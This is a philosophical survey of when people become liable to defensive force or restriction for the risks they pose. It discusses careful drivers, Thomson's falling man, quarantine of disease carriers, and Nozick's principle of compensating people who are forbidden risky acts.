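McMahan replies that the comparison with the pilot fails because the facts justify the pilot's act but not the driver's. He thinks it would be unjust for the driver to endanger the pedestrian and then kill her to stop her from defending herself. This is a good answer to the idea that the driver and pedestrian may kill each other, but it does less to help the flu carrier, who seems to remain liable to lethal force if nothing else would save the person he is about to infect.

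Scaling makes that result less extreme. On Bazargan's account, the carrier's slight responsibility might make him liable to a good deal of inconvenience, but not to death. Bazargan also ignores negligible risks, but whether a risk is negligible depends on how one describes it. The chance that a well-kept car will fail in one particular way and hit a child in a front garden is negligible, while the chance that driving will kill someone is not.

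Burri doubts that a numerical cut-off for risky activities could work. If the limit were one chance in a million of serious harm per hour, an experienced owner walking a gentle dog could not tell whether he was above or below it. The answer would depend on whether he compared himself with all dog walkers, experienced ones, or experienced ones in a particular year. Her own test is whether an activity comes with duties of care. This avoids the calculation but counts walking a dog as risky. It does exclude freak accidents, such as the noise of a passing car giving a heart patient a heart attack on his porch. The driver isn't responsible, because drivers' duties of care don't exist to prevent that.

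The objection is weaker when the risks aren't mutual. Bazargan describes a driver passing through a poor village where cars are rare. The driver has a real chance of hitting somebody, but each villager has almost no chance of being hit, so going for a walk doesn't count as accepting the risk. The same is true of living near a plant that could poison a whole city. The residents may put others at risk by driving or spreading flu, but they don't expose the plant's owner to anything comparable.

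### Choice and luck

Burri accepts that the careful driver differs in principle from the homeowner whose light switch kills a neighbour, but she questions whether that difference could make the driver lose his right to live. The argument from fairness depends on *luck egalitarianism*, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through sheer bad luck, but not through their own choices. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished the luck of someone who buys shares that fall in value from that of someone hit by a meteorite. On McMahan's side of the argument, the driver is like the investor, since he took a gamble and lost.

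But not everyone can easily avoid running a risk. Burri imagines that the driver has a disability that makes walking painful, dislikes driving because of the danger, and always thinks carefully before going out. The pedestrian loves walking and has no driving licence. It seems unfair to make the driver bear all the harm from a risk that she would gladly have avoided.

Burri then imagines a society in which everyone has the same abilities and options and drives about the same amount. The pedestrian drives too, so he can't say that the driver made a choice he wouldn't have made himself, and only luck separates them. Similarly, if two investors do the same research and one loses money, his choice doesn't make it fairer for him to be the loser.

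Even where people choose differently, luck egalitarianism doesn't determine what their choices should cost them. One society might make drivers bear every cost of driving, and another might let the costs of careful driving fall where they may. Burri argues that both arrangements are fair if everyone knows the rules and has equally good options. She concludes that responsibility supports the driver's liability only if five conditions hold:

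- People have equal opportunities.
- They can reasonably avoid the risky activity.
- They know in advance that they will bear the cost.
- There are independent moral reasons for making them bear it.
- The risks are not mutual.

These conditions rarely all hold. Burri also thinks that whether someone has lost the right to live shouldn't depend so heavily on how just their society is, which is one reason she favours culpability.

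Bazargan had already answered a related complaint, that it is unfair to hold people liable when they have done everything they were morally required to do. The walker who broke into the cabin still has to pay for the window. If someone sets off legal fireworks with every precaution and a stray rocket hits a passer-by in the eye, the passer-by may well be able to sue. The law often holds people liable for harm they cause by hunting, transporting explosives or keeping venomous snakes, even if they were careful.

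However, paying for a window is very different from dying. Bazargan argues that the difference is less sharp than it looks, because having to pay can also cause physical harm. In his example, a man injures himself and someone else, has to pay for the other person's operations, and then can't afford his own. But the man was negligent, so the example doesn't show that a blameless person could be liable to physical harm. Bazargan claims only to have answered the complaint about unfairness, not to have proved that the driver is liable.

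According to Oliver's *Liability and Culpability* (2018), the claim that choosing to impose risks can make someone liable is plausible only if we first distinguish imposing a risk on others from accepting one ourselves. The comparison with investors blurs this distinction, because an investor risks his own money while the driver risks someone else's life. This difference strengthens the pedestrian's case, but it doesn't show how much the driver should lose.

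Burri's conditions are easier to meet for a hazardous business than for a trip to the cinema. A company can usually choose a different line of work, its neighbours impose no similar risk on it, and the government can announce in advance that the company will bear the cost of stopping any danger. Burri also takes from economics an independent argument for such a rule, that people who must pay the full costs of an activity are more likely to do the right amount of it. Equal opportunity would still be missing, but these points make a reasonable case for strict licence conditions. They offer much less support for force without warning, and Burri notes that people might be worse off if everyone armed themselves against careful drivers.

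### Scaling by the right at stake

Quong rejects the idea that the permitted harm should rise with the attacker's responsibility. He starts with a man who is about to break a woman's finger, knowing that she can stop him only by killing him. The broken finger counts as 10 units of harm and death as 1,000. The man is fully responsible for forcing her to choose, so responsibility alone seems to allow her to kill him to save her finger.

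One could avoid this by counting harm to the man at, say, a tenth of its normal weight. His death would then count as 100 units, which is still more than the harm to her finger. But suppose a thousand murderers are about to kill her by each pressing a button. If each of their deaths counts as 100 and hers counts as 1,000, she may kill ten of them at most, whereas Quong thinks she may kill them all. He grants that nobody has explicitly defended a theory that relies on responsibility so completely.

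More often, philosophers let other considerations set the maximum harm a defender may inflict, and lower it when the attacker is less responsible. Quong imagines an attacker who is about to break a woman's arm, a harm of 30 units. She can stop him only by inflicting 90. If he were fully responsible, 90 would be the most she could permissibly inflict. Because he is acting under duress, the limit falls to 80. She would have to let him break her arm to spare him an extra 10 units of harm, although he is the one attacking her.

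A defender of scaling can say that putting all 90 units on the attacker comes closest to the ideal division. Quong replies that responsibility then makes no difference to what she may do. He also finds it puzzling that she could owe the attacker compensation for harm that didn't wrong him. Bazargan's combined justification explains the compensation better, because the last 10 units do infringe the attacker's rights. Quong accepts that this kind of justification sometimes works, but thinks it has counterintuitive results when combined with scaling.

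On Quong's alternative, the permitted harm depends on the *stringency* of the threatened right, meaning how hard it would be to justify overriding it. Saving one person from broken legs might justify overriding one right, while only saving fifty lives might justify overriding another. Quong thinks stringency depends on how the right reflects a person's moral status, how badly violating it would hurt them, and how the harm comes about. Rights against intentional harm are stronger than rights against accidental harm, so a man who attacks a shopkeeper on a gangster's orders may be liable to more harm than a reckless driver, even if the gangster's threats greatly reduce the attacker's responsibility.

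Quong (2020) still rejected scaling by responsibility in his book on defensive force. *Quong on Proportionality in Self-defense and the "Stringency Principle"* offers a counterexample to his alternative and objects that he does not argue for his way of measuring stringency. It criticizes a version in which the permitted force is equivalent to the threatened right. In the 2013 version, the force may exceed that right, because a victim who could only match her attacker would be doing something less serious to him than he was doing to her.

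In another of Quong's examples, a criminal threatens to break a man's legs unless he cuts off a woman's legs. Bazargan replies that even if duress reduces the man's liability, he could still be liable to be killed to save her legs. A fully culpable attacker might be liable to a fate worse than death, so the man could be liable to less than that and still be liable to death.

On Quong's view, the careful driver is not liable at all, because the driver threatens no right. But when a blameless person does threaten a right, Quong's view can be harsher than McMahan's and Bazargan's. Suppose a plant's neighbours have a right that its owner not run it, but the owner has good but misleading evidence that they don't. McMahan and Bazargan would hold him liable to less harm than an owner who knew about the right. On Quong's view, the authorities may do as much to one owner as to the other if both threaten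 the same right in the same way.

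## The view that posing a threat is enough, and the practice of quarantine

The careful driver and the plant owner both chose to do something risky, but in a case that Robert Nozick published in 1974, the person who poses the threat made no choice. A villain throws a man down a deep well at a woman who is stuck at the bottom. If the man lands on her, she will die and he will survive. She has a ray gun that can disintegrate him before he reaches her, and Nozick asks whether she may use it.

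The man is not to blame and took no risk, so Ferzan, Quong and McMahan all hold that he isn't liable to lethal force. Judith Jarvis Thomson disagrees. She thinks he has no right to be spared by the woman, because he is about to violate the woman's right not to be killed.

### Thomson's argument

In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) starts with an ordinary attack and removes one feature at a time. In the first case, a man who hates a woman chases her across a meadow in a truck, and she can save herself only by blowing it up, which she clearly may do. In the second, the driver is blameless because someone has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. Thomson thinks the woman may still blow up the truck, so the driver's fault can't be what justifies it. The third case, which McMahan later adapted, involves no attack. A man has been pushed off a cliff, and the woman below can save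 herself by shifting her awning so that he bounces off it and dies on the road. Thomson thinks she may do this too.

In all three cases, the man will kill the woman unless she kills him. Thomson denies that this is enough. If it were, the man who hates the woman could shoot her as soon as she aimed at his truck, because she would then be about to kill him. Her explanation appeals to rights instead:

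1. Other things being equal, everyone has a right that others not kill them.
2. None of the three men has any right to kill the woman, so each will violate her right if he kills her.
3. If she can prevent this only by killing him, he no longer has a right that she not kill him.
4. So she may kill him.

The second step is the controversial one, because most people think of violating a right as something a person does, usually culpably. Thomson replies that whether an act is permissible is a separate question from whether the person who does it is at fault. Suppose a man buys what he thinks is poison to kill his sick wife, but it is really the only cure for her illness. He is permitted to give it to her, although he will be gravely at fault. Conversely, someone can be faultless in doing what is not permitted. The drugged driver would have a complete excuse for running the woman over, but it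 would still be impermissible for him to do so.

Thomson says less about the man from the cliff, who isn't doing anything. She does mention the philosopher Frances Kamm's observation that if he could steer away from the woman as he fell, he would have to do so even at considerable sacrifice to himself. That sacrifice could be greater than the one a bystander would have to make to save her. This would make sense if he were about to violate her right.

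On Thomson's account, outsiders may kill the falling man to save the woman, and he may not fight back. Bystanders remain protected, so if the woman is running from a gunman and the only way out is a narrow bridge with someone already on it, she may not knock him off. Thomson also accepts limits on defence against people who do pose threats. Nobody may kill to keep a hat, and she leaves open whether a woman may kill a blameless attacker to save her left foot. She also leaves open what is permitted when the harm is only probable, as it usually is for a public authority.

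### Falling people and falling stones

Thomson has to answer McMahan's comparison between the falling man and a boulder, because if the man can violate a right, it seems that the boulder can too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible reply: only moral agents have duties, and the man is a moral agent even while he falls. People can also fail in a duty without choosing to, as when someone forgets a lunch he promised to attend. But that person could have written the lunch down, while the falling man never had a chance to do anything about his fall.

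McMahan and Michael Otsuka argue that the falling man is no more responsible for the danger than someone standing beside the well. The woman may not use a bystander as a shield, so they conclude that she may not disintegrate the falling man either. This follows only if responsibility is the only difference that could matter. Thomson can reply that the woman would be safe if the falling man weren't there, whereas the bystander's absence wouldn't change the danger.

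That reply raises a problem about people who are in the way. Someone who maliciously blocks the exit from a burning building seems liable to defensive force. If neither fault nor agency is necessary for violating a right, someone who unknowingly blocks the exit should be liable too. Yet Thomson holds that the man on the narrow bridge isn't liable. She needs to explain why he isn't violating the woman's right to escape, and she can't do that by saying he means no harm.

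Thomson's view still has defenders. In work from 2026, Clark uses it against Quong, who makes liability depend on mistakes about other people's rights. Clark points out that people can also be mistaken about whether they are endangering anyone. A plant manager might respect everybody's rights but wrongly believe that nobody lives downwind. Clark thinks the best account of what it means to treat people as if they had no rights supports Thomson.

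### A permission to prefer one's own life

Quong agrees that the woman in the well may use her ray gun, but he thinks the falling man keeps his right to live. He said on Public Ethics Radio that people may give their own lives somewhat more weight than those lives have from an impersonal point of view. He considers the case a tragedy in which both people are innocent and she may infringe the man's right. The man has the same permission, so he may fire back if he also has a ray gun.

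A permission to favour oneself could easily allow too much. Thomson imagines villains who starve a prisoner and then put a plump baby in his cell to tempt him. He may not eat the baby, however much he values his own life. Quong answers that people may not save themselves by using someone else, or the space that person is entitled to occupy. The prisoner needs the baby to survive, whereas the woman in the well would be just as safe if the falling man vanished.

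Thomson doubts that anyone can explain why a permission that exists because my own life is in danger should apply only against people who are about to kill me. She also thinks that if I may do something to save my own life, I may also do it to save someone I love. Some defenders of personal permissions accept this and extend them to family and friends. Thomson objects that whether anyone may defend a man could then depend on whether he was charming enough for somebody to love him.

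Extending the permission in this way wouldn't help a public official much either, because the person she wants to lock up is usually as much a fellow citizen as the people she wants to protect.

### Giving both people's harm equal weight

Vallentyne, in *Foreword for the Participants in the Penn Workshop on Targeted Killing*, takes a position between Thomson's and McMahan's. He thinks people may use force against someone who is about to cross the boundaries set by their rights, even if that person wrongs nobody, as when the wind blows a man into someone. He calls this an *intrusion*, a term that doesn't imply that a falling body can act wrongly. In his view, an intruder who isn't responsible for the harm has more protection than a murderer but less than a bystander.

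The amount of protection depends on a calculation. Suppose someone who couldn't have known better is about to turn on a light that terrorists have wired to a bomb, and the explosion will do a woman 10 units of harm. She has these options:

| What she does | Harm to her | Harm to him | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Full defence | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate defence | 1 | 2 | 3 |
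| Weak defence | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Moderate defence produces the smallest total, so she may do him up to 2 units of harm. She may also choose the weak defence, but not the full one. If he were blamelessly responsible for all 10 units, Vallentyne would allow her a larger total, and she could choose full defence. Vallentyne admits that he has no compelling argument for the size of this increase.

If the woman in the well can only kill or die, the total harm is the same either way, so she may kill. But suppose death counts as 10 units of harm, and she has a third option that would do 1 unit to the man and 8 to her. The total would be only 9, so she would no longer be permitted to kill him. She would have to accept an injury four-fifths as bad as death to spare a man who was about to land on her. Thomson would probably find that too much to ask.

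Vallentyne judges whether force is justified by expected harm, so on his view a 1 percent chance of a terrible injury in ten years can justify some force today. He thinks common sense is wrong to treat an attack that is 90 percent likely in two years differently from one that is 90 percent likely in two minutes. For him, the delay matters only because it usually leaves time for gentler measures.

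The probabilities are supposed to be objective ones, not estimates based on the evidence, which makes this view less useful to an authority than it seems. Vallentyne acknowledges that if the present state of the world fully determines the future, every such probability is either zero or one. In that case nobody may use force against people who will in fact never hurt anyone, and an official has no way of knowing who those people are. He also defends only a person's right to protect herself, although he hopes to extend it to protecting others.

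### A duty to keep one's own body from hurting others

Tadros thinks philosophers have gone wrong by concentrating on death. In his version of the well, a tornado has blown a man in, and the woman at the bottom can save herself by forcing either the man to push himself away from her or a bystander to push him away. Whoever does it will get hurt. Tadros thinks the bystander might have a duty to give up a finger to save the woman's life, but not a leg. He thinks the falling man clearly may not refuse to give up a leg.

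He explains this by arguing that people have a special responsibility for their own bodies. They are entitled to most of the benefits of having those bodies, so they should bear more of the burdens. The woman may enforce the man's duty, just as a victim may enforce a bystander's smaller duty to help, so he is liable to lose a leg. Killing him would need an additional justification, such as being the lesser evil.

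Tadros thinks our reactions to accidents support the idea. In his example, a man backs his car out of his drive and kills a baby that a neighbour has left under the wheel. He had no reason to look there, but he ought to apologise to the mother, even if it means missing an important job interview. His wife, who sent him out for eggs, has a weaker duty, and the television chef whose recipe called for eggs has almost none. Tadros admits he has no theory of how quickly such duties weaken along a chain of causes.

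His argument is more persuasive than Thomson's because he claims less. Someone can doubt that the falling man has lost his right to live and still think that he owes the woman more than a stranger does. The argument might also apply to property. A plant owner gets the profits, so by similar reasoning he should pay more than a passer-by to make the plant safe, even if the fault was undetectable.

### Contagious disease as a case of self-defence

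People with dangerous infections are the closest everyday parallel to the man in the well. They may have caught the disease through no fault of their own, and they can kill others just by being near them. Governments isolate people who are ill and quarantine people who may be infected but have no symptoms. In the early 1990s, New York City detained some tuberculosis patients who wouldn't cooperate with treatment.

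In *Contagious Disease and Self-Defence*, Wilkinson (2007) argues that a government can justify much of the practice of quarantine as defence of its citizens. This is a stronger justification than that compulsion does more good than harm. A surgeon may not take part of a healthy man's liver by force, even to save a patient's life, but someone may do at least that much harm to an attacker to save her own. If carriers count as threats, the state may do things to them that their rights would otherwise rule out.

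Wilkinson treats the state as a third party. If a passer-by may protect a victim from an attacker, he reasons, so may the state, which can also offer a fair hearing that a passer-by can't. He thinks citizens' own rights to defend themselves are one source of the state's authority, so he isn't drawing an analogy between public health and self-defence.

The usual limits on defence then apply. If it is enough for a nurse to watch a tuberculosis patient take his pills, officials may not lock him up. But they don't have to choose the gentlest measure however burdensome it would be to carry out, just as a victim doesn't have to move to Australia and change her identity to avoid an attacker. Proportionality rules out quarantine for the common cold. Wilkinson thinks compulsion is proportionate whenever it averts at least as much harm as it causes.

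Talk of a society defending itself has a bad history. In 1927 Justice Holmes of the US Supreme Court cited a ruling on smallpox vaccination when he upheld the compulsory sterilisation of a woman whom officials had classed as an "imbecile". Wilkinson answers that his argument covers only harm to individuals, such as catching tuberculosis, not the supposed weakening of a nation. By that standard, officials who want to compel someone should be able to say who is in danger and how those people might be harmed.

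### What a warning changes

Thomson and McMahan would disagree about a carrier who can't help being dangerous. Wilkinson thinks public health officials can usually avoid the dispute, because what carriers do once they know they are dangerous matters more than how they caught the disease. Like the plant manager who hears about his failing pump, a carrier becomes responsible for the danger, and perhaps culpable, if she ignores a credible warning and advice on how to avoid infecting people. The same is true of a nurse who caught the disease while caring for patients.

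Some people can't act on a warning, including small children and people with severe mental impairments. Wilkinson suggests that they also lack the rights that compulsion would infringe. Parents may, for example, keep a child with rubella indoors even if the child wants to go out and play. The suggestion is convincing for an afternoon at home but much less so for a long stay in a locked ward, since even a small child seems to have some claim against that. Wilkinson allows that some people may have the relevant rights without being responsible for what they do. The dispute between Thomson and McMahan still applies to them.

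The case of Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, shows how much the warning matters. In 1907 the city's health department concluded that she was spreading typhoid through her cooking, although she was healthy, and confined her on an island in the East River. She didn't believe it, and a private laboratory that tested her samples found no typhoid. The department let her go in 1910 after she promised to stop cooking for a living. In 1915 officials traced an outbreak at a maternity hospital to its cook, who was Mallon working under a false name. They sent her back to the island, where she died in 1938.

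Wilkinson's argument fits the second confinement better than the first. In 1907 few people had heard that a healthy person could spread typhoid, and Mallon had test results that supported her. By 1915 she had promised not to cook and was hiding her identity. Even then, the warning helps to explain why officials could stop her from cooking, but not why they had to keep her on an island for 23 years. She might have been no danger if they had paid her a cook's wage to do something else.

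A warning also makes a carrier responsible only if she can reasonably follow it. A man who shares one room with his family can't avoid them, even if a doctor tells him to. Before officials hold him responsible for staying there, they should offer him somewhere else to sleep.

### People who may not be dangerous at all

Wilkinson does not think self-defence justifies quarantine. When officials seal off a block of flats because one resident is ill, some of the others are probably uninfected. The uninfected residents pose no threat, so they are bystanders, and nobody may harm a bystander in self-defence. The same argument applies to compulsory screening and mass vaccination.

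He distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. An infected person is a source of danger even though she might not pass on the disease. Someone who has merely been near an infected person might not be a source of danger at all. Officials can estimate the chance that she is, but they base that estimate on her belonging to a group.

Officials could reply that they are making a reasonable mistake, like someone who shoots at a convincing but fake attacker. Wilkinson answers with a case in which a hundred people were present when a policeman was killed. Ninety-nine took part and one tried to save him. Each is 99 percent likely to be guilty, but a court with no other evidence couldn't convict them all, because it would know that one of them was innocent. Wilkinson also doesn't think it helps to say that officials intend to confine only the infected, because they intend to confine each particular person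 they confine, and almost any harm can be described in a way that makes it unintended.

The story is less decisive than it looks. Suppose officials quarantine a hundred travellers one at a time over a year, each on strong evidence. Each decision could be a reasonable mistake, yet by the end they can be almost certain that some were harmless. The same is true of a police force that sometimes has to shoot people who seem to be reaching for a gun. If knowing this ruled out quarantine, it would seem to rule out most organised use of defensive force. Also, a court punishes people, which requires more certainty than keeping them at home for a few weeks.

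Wilkinson's more modest conclusion is easier to accept. Measures that single out the people who are really dangerous are easier to justify as self-defence, so officials have a strong reason to test people and release those who test negative. He argues only that quarantine needs another justification, such as the amount of harm it prevents.

### Expected benefit and easy rescue

Giubilini, Douglas and colleagues (2017) argue in *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health* that the state may impose quarantine when the expected benefits outweigh the expected costs, including the moral cost of coercion. They also require that the disease be severe, that officials prefer less restrictive measures, and that the restrictions be proportionate to the threat. These conditions exclude quarantine for stomach flu, even if it would do more good than harm.

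Their main example is Sella Kafta, a village of 1,000 people in Sierra Leone. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015, one woman there died of the disease, and soldiers and police kept the whole village under quarantine for three weeks. At times people couldn't even go from one house to another.

In total, the villagers lost more than 57 years of free movement. Such a loss could still be worthwhile, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each villager had a 1-in-200 chance of being infected, and each infected person who moved around freely would cause two deaths. Confining one villager would then prevent a hundredth of a death on average. If each person who died would lose 40 years of life, three weeks of confinement would save about 21 weeks of life. If the chance of infection were only 1 in 2,000, it would save about two weeks, and the case for quarantine would be much weaker.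 Unlike Wilkinson's argument, this one doesn't depend on whether a particular villager was infected.

Giubilini and colleagues think the state should look for a stronger justification than expected benefit, because the people it confines might have no duty to cooperate. They propose the duty of *easy rescue*. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who walks past a drowning child must pull the child out, even if it means getting muddy. Singer's principle is very demanding, since it requires any sacrifice that isn't comparable in importance to the harm it prevents. In Giubilini and colleagues' version, people have to help only if the benefit is large relative to the sacrifice, and they never have to make a sacrifice they can't reasonably bear, no matter how much good it would do.

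This duty applies to bystanders too, so it offers a way around Wilkinson's problem. An uninfected villager poses no threat, but she may still have to stay at home for three weeks if that is a reasonable burden and nobody can yet tell who is infected. She is like the bystander in Tadros's well case, who might have to give up a finger. If tests then show that one of her neighbours is infected, he may have to put up with more than she does, because the danger comes from his own body.

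The ceiling matters because quarantine can be dreadful. During the same outbreak, many quarantined families in Liberia got no food supplies and often couldn't contact relatives. Confinement can also expose healthy people to infected ones. Giubilini and colleagues don't think people have a duty of easy rescue to endure such conditions for long. They think the state might still be justified in imposing them if enough were at stake, but its justification would be weaker.

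### Dangerous bodies and dangerous choices

People who accept quarantine accept that the state may confine someone who has done nothing wrong. They don't have to agree with Thomson, though, because they could think that the person has an enforceable duty to stay at home, or that the benefits are large enough to override his rights. Quarantine is also a poor guide to when lethal force is legitimate. It usually lasts a few weeks, and hardly anyone thinks that officials may shoot a patient merely because he is infectious.

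A plant owner, unlike a patient, is dangerous because of what he chooses to do. In that respect he is more like someone in *preventive detention*, which means keeping an offender locked up after he has served the time he deserves, because he might commit another crime. Many writers who object strongly to preventive detention say little against quarantine. Douglas (2019), in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, examines and rejects six reasons for thinking that preventive detention is always worse in at least one respect.

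Four of the reasons for treating preventive detention differently from quarantine are that it protects the public less, makes people more dangerous by labelling them, carries more stigma and adds to inequality. Douglas replies that these things may often be true but aren't always. Detaining an unreformed terrorist may protect the public more than quarantining someone who merely lives in an affected area. Quarantine can also make people more dangerous by infecting them, HIV has carried a heavy moral stigma, and tuberculosis is more common among homeless people and prisoners.

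Another reason given for objecting to preventive detention but not to quarantine is that nobody deserves preventive detention. Nobody deserves quarantine either, and Douglas finds no good explanation of why courts should have to consider what people deserve while health officials can ignore it.

The most interesting reason concerns respect. An offender, unlike a virus, can respond to arguments, so locking him up may seem to treat him like a wild animal. Douglas points out that central motorway barriers also treat drivers as if nobody could reason with them, and drivers don't find this insulting. Officials can also combine detention with therapy that appeals to a person's reason. And expecting people to behave badly doesn't always seem disrespectful, for example when a tax office pays special attention to the very rich.

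Douglas concludes only that preventive detention isn't always worse than quarantine. He leaves whether it usually is to people who study how detention works in practice. His argument does make it harder to claim that officials may restrain people whose bodies are dangerous but never people whose choices are dangerous. Wilkinson sets aside property rights and the regulation of business, so applying his argument to an industrial plant would extend it. The extension seems fairly small if the measure is an inspection or a temporary shutdown, since the owner can understand a warning and act on it.

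### What officials owe the people they confine

Douglas reports that most people think quarantine should be as mild as possible and come with treatment, and that some would add compensation. Whether people have a right to compensation from the state depends on which view is correct. If Thomson is right, an infected person, unlike an uninfected neighbour, may have no right against confinement that is necessary to save lives, and so perhaps no claim to payment for it. On Tadros's view, if the state could compensate a bystander but doesn't intend to, it may wrong her even if she has a duty to help.

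In practice, officials can't sort people in this way during a quarantine, because they impose it when they don't know who is infected. They could test everyone afterwards and pay only those who were healthy, but that would give people a reason to hide their symptoms. Paying everyone seems simpler and safer.

Giubilini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They think the state should provide food, clean water, medical care, protection from infection, a way to talk to relatives and money for lost earnings, and that other countries should help if it can't afford to. In Sella Kafta, aid organisations supplied food, water and solar-powered telephones, and helped on the farms so that the crops didn't rot. By their argument, such help has to come during the confinement, because without it the villagers may have no duty to stay.

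## The view that risky acts may be forbidden if those stopped are compensated

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argues that a community may sometimes forbid an act that might never hurt anyone, but must make up for certain losses the ban causes the person it stops. This condition applies to risky activities in general and resembles the one Giubilini and colleagues set for quarantine.

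Nozick starts from natural rights, which people have even without a government. He pictures these rights as a boundary around each person, which others cross if they injure or rob her without her consent. A system could let people cross boundaries as long as they paid for the damage, but Nozick thinks people would live in fear under it. A man who knows that someone may break his arm will still be afraid, even if he would then receive $500 more than full compensation. Some injuries are also impossible to compensate, and an attacker might not have the money to pay for the others. Nozick concludes that a community may forbid assault outright.

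### How small a chance of harm violates a right

Most car journeys don't cross anyone's boundary, but every journey might. Nozick asks how slight the chance of harm can be before taking it violates someone's rights. It seems sensible to tolerate less risk when the harm would be worse. One way to do this is to compare the expected harm with a fixed value that is the same for every act:

*An act violates a person's rights if the probability of harm to her, multiplied by the size of the harm, is at least the fixed value.*

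Nozick can't find a workable value for the expected harm at which an act violates someone's rights. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the value can't be higher than a penny. Suppose that death counts as a loss of $10 million, or a billion pennies. Exposing a neighbour to a one-in-a-billion chance of death then also causes an expected harm of one penny, and so violates her rights. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, suggests that the chance of killing a neighbour by making toast is on the order of one in billions. A value low enough to rule out stealing a penny could therefore also forbid making toast.

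Nozick suspected it may be a mistake to look for a probability cutoff at all. A better theory might sort risky acts by some other feature, and forbid one act while permitting another with higher expected harm. He didn't know of a satisfactory theory of this kind.

Risks also add up. A railway may be at least as dangerous to a passer-by as a game of Russian roulette played on him with a gun that has enough empty chambers. Many such activities may each be too safe to worry anyone but dangerous together. Banning them all would be excessive, and without a government, nobody has the authority to choose which may continue.

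### Three ways to treat a risky act

Without a cutoff, a community still has to do something about risky acts. Nozick lists three possibilities:

1. *Ban the act.* The community punishes anyone who does it, even if nobody gets hurt.
2. *Pay the injured.* People may do it if they compensate those whose boundaries they actually cross.
3. *Pay the exposed.* People may do it if they compensate everyone they put at risk, whether or not any harm follows.

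Suppose a workshop gives each of its 1,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance per year of an injury that would cost $10,000. If the workshop has to compensate only those who are injured, it pays $10,000 to about one person a year. If it has to compensate everyone exposed to the risk, it pays each neighbour $10 a year. The average cost is the same, and Nozick points out that people can turn one arrangement into the other, for example by pooling their $10 payments in a fund for whoever gets hurt.

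Neighbours who would receive money only after an injury can also sell their right to it in advance. This is useful when the harm is death, because a dead person can't enjoy a payment to his estate. If the estate would receive $5 million and the chance of death is one in 100,000, a company might pay the neighbour up to $50 for the right to that payment, and he could spend the money while he is alive.

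Paying people for the risks they are exposed to seems fairer to Nozick than the alternatives, but someone would have to trace every risk, price it and collect the money. He considers a simpler scheme from the legal philosopher Charles Fried. It is a pool in which everyone allows everyone else to impose normal risks of death and receives the same permission in return, so no one has to pay. Nozick objects that a child who dies in an accident has received nothing comparable to what the driver gained, even if most children grow up to drive.

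Fried's pool works best for activities that nearly everyone takes part in. It works poorly for a dangerous chemical plant, because the residents would take on a serious risk and get in return only permission to run chemical plants of their own.

### The driver with epilepsy

Suppose the community bans people with epilepsy from driving. A driver with epilepsy might never hurt anyone, but nobody can tell in advance. Nozick asks why the driver should bear the whole burden of that uncertainty. He now has to pay for taxis or a chauffeur so that others can be safer, and Nozick thinks they should compensate him.

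But Nozick doesn't think people must compensate everyone they stop. He thinks someone who prevents a man from playing Russian roulette on her owes him nothing, and that residents who forbid a factory owner from using an efficient but very dangerous process don't owe him the profits he loses.

Nozick first tries to explain the difference by saying that almost everyone drives, whereas few people play Russian roulette or use the dangerous process. But this depends on how the act is described, since Russian roulette is also a dangerous way of having fun, and running the factory is a dangerous way of earning a living. So he asks instead whether the ban leaves someone at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation. His *principle of compensation* requires those who forbid acts that only might harm others to compensate the people they stop for any such disadvantage.

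A factory owner who has other profitable options is not disadvantaged in this sense. If the dangerous process were his only way to earn a living, he might be. Nozick even allows that a man might be owed compensation if he could enjoy nothing except playing Russian roulette on others with a gun of 100,000 chambers, though he admits this is far-fetched.

In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Handfield distinguishes three amounts a community might pay someone it stops from acting. *Market compensation* is what the person could have got by bargaining. *Full compensation* is just enough to leave him no worse off in his own eyes. *Compensation for disadvantage* can be lower still, because it ignores unusual tastes.

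Some invented figures show how they differ. Running a car would cost the driver with epilepsy $4,000 a year, and taxis would cost him $10,000. He loves driving, and would want another $1,000 a year for giving it up. If he drives, he has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of killing someone, while the taxis that would replace his car have a one-in-20,000 chance. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the ban is worth $9,500 a year to the town.

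| What the town might pay | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Compensation for disadvantage | $6,000 |
| Full compensation | $7,000 |
| The most he could get by bargaining | $9,500 |

On Nozick's principle, the town owes the driver $6,000 for the ban. If 10,000 residents share the cost equally, each pays 60 cents for 95 cents' worth of safety. If a new medicine cut his risk to one in 2,000, the ban would be worth only $4,500, so the town would have no reason to pay for it and he would keep driving. Nozick thinks this is the right result, because the ban would cost the driver more than everybody else would gain.

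Nozick argues that the town doesn't have to bargain with the driver the way it would have to if it wanted to buy his house. In his view, someone who buys a house gets something from the seller, whereas people who pay a driver to stay off the road are no better off than if he didn't exist, so the driver has no claim to a share of what they gain. Nozick also says the town might have a right to stop him only on condition that it pays. This is his reply to the objection that the town either has a right to stop the driver and owes him nothing, or has no right to stop him and should leave him alone.

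The weak point is the idea of disadvantage, of which Nozick admits he has no theory. Handfield infers from the rest of the book that disadvantage must be measured objectively, since Nozick would give no extra compensation to a man who misses the thrill of hunting down people who have wronged him. That would explain why the town can ignore the driver's love of driving. But visiting a dying parent every day is neither an unusual taste nor part of everyone's normal life, so it is harder to say what the town should do about a driver who needs his car for that.

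Compensation costs much more when the authorities lock people up. Nozick thinks preventive detention is illegitimate if the danger depends on a wrong decision that the person has not yet made. Where detention might be legitimate, he suggests that the public would have to provide something like a fenced resort with hotels and recreational facilities, pleasant enough that other people tried to get in. He describes such places to show supporters of detention what they would have to pay for, not to recommend them. Mary Mallon's years of confinement on an island fell far short of this standard.

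### A risk to everyone alive

Suppose careful researchers plan an experiment that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. A rule that they must pay the injured is useless if nobody survives. Nor could people sell their right to payment beforehand, since no company would buy a right it could collect on only after everyone was dead.

Insurance fails for the same reason. Nozick considers whether a community may forbid people to drive if they couldn't pay for the damage they might do. He concludes that the community would have to compensate poor drivers for the ban. Since they could spend that money on insurance, he suggests that the cheapest solution might be to insure them at public expense. The researchers couldn't buy such a policy at any price.

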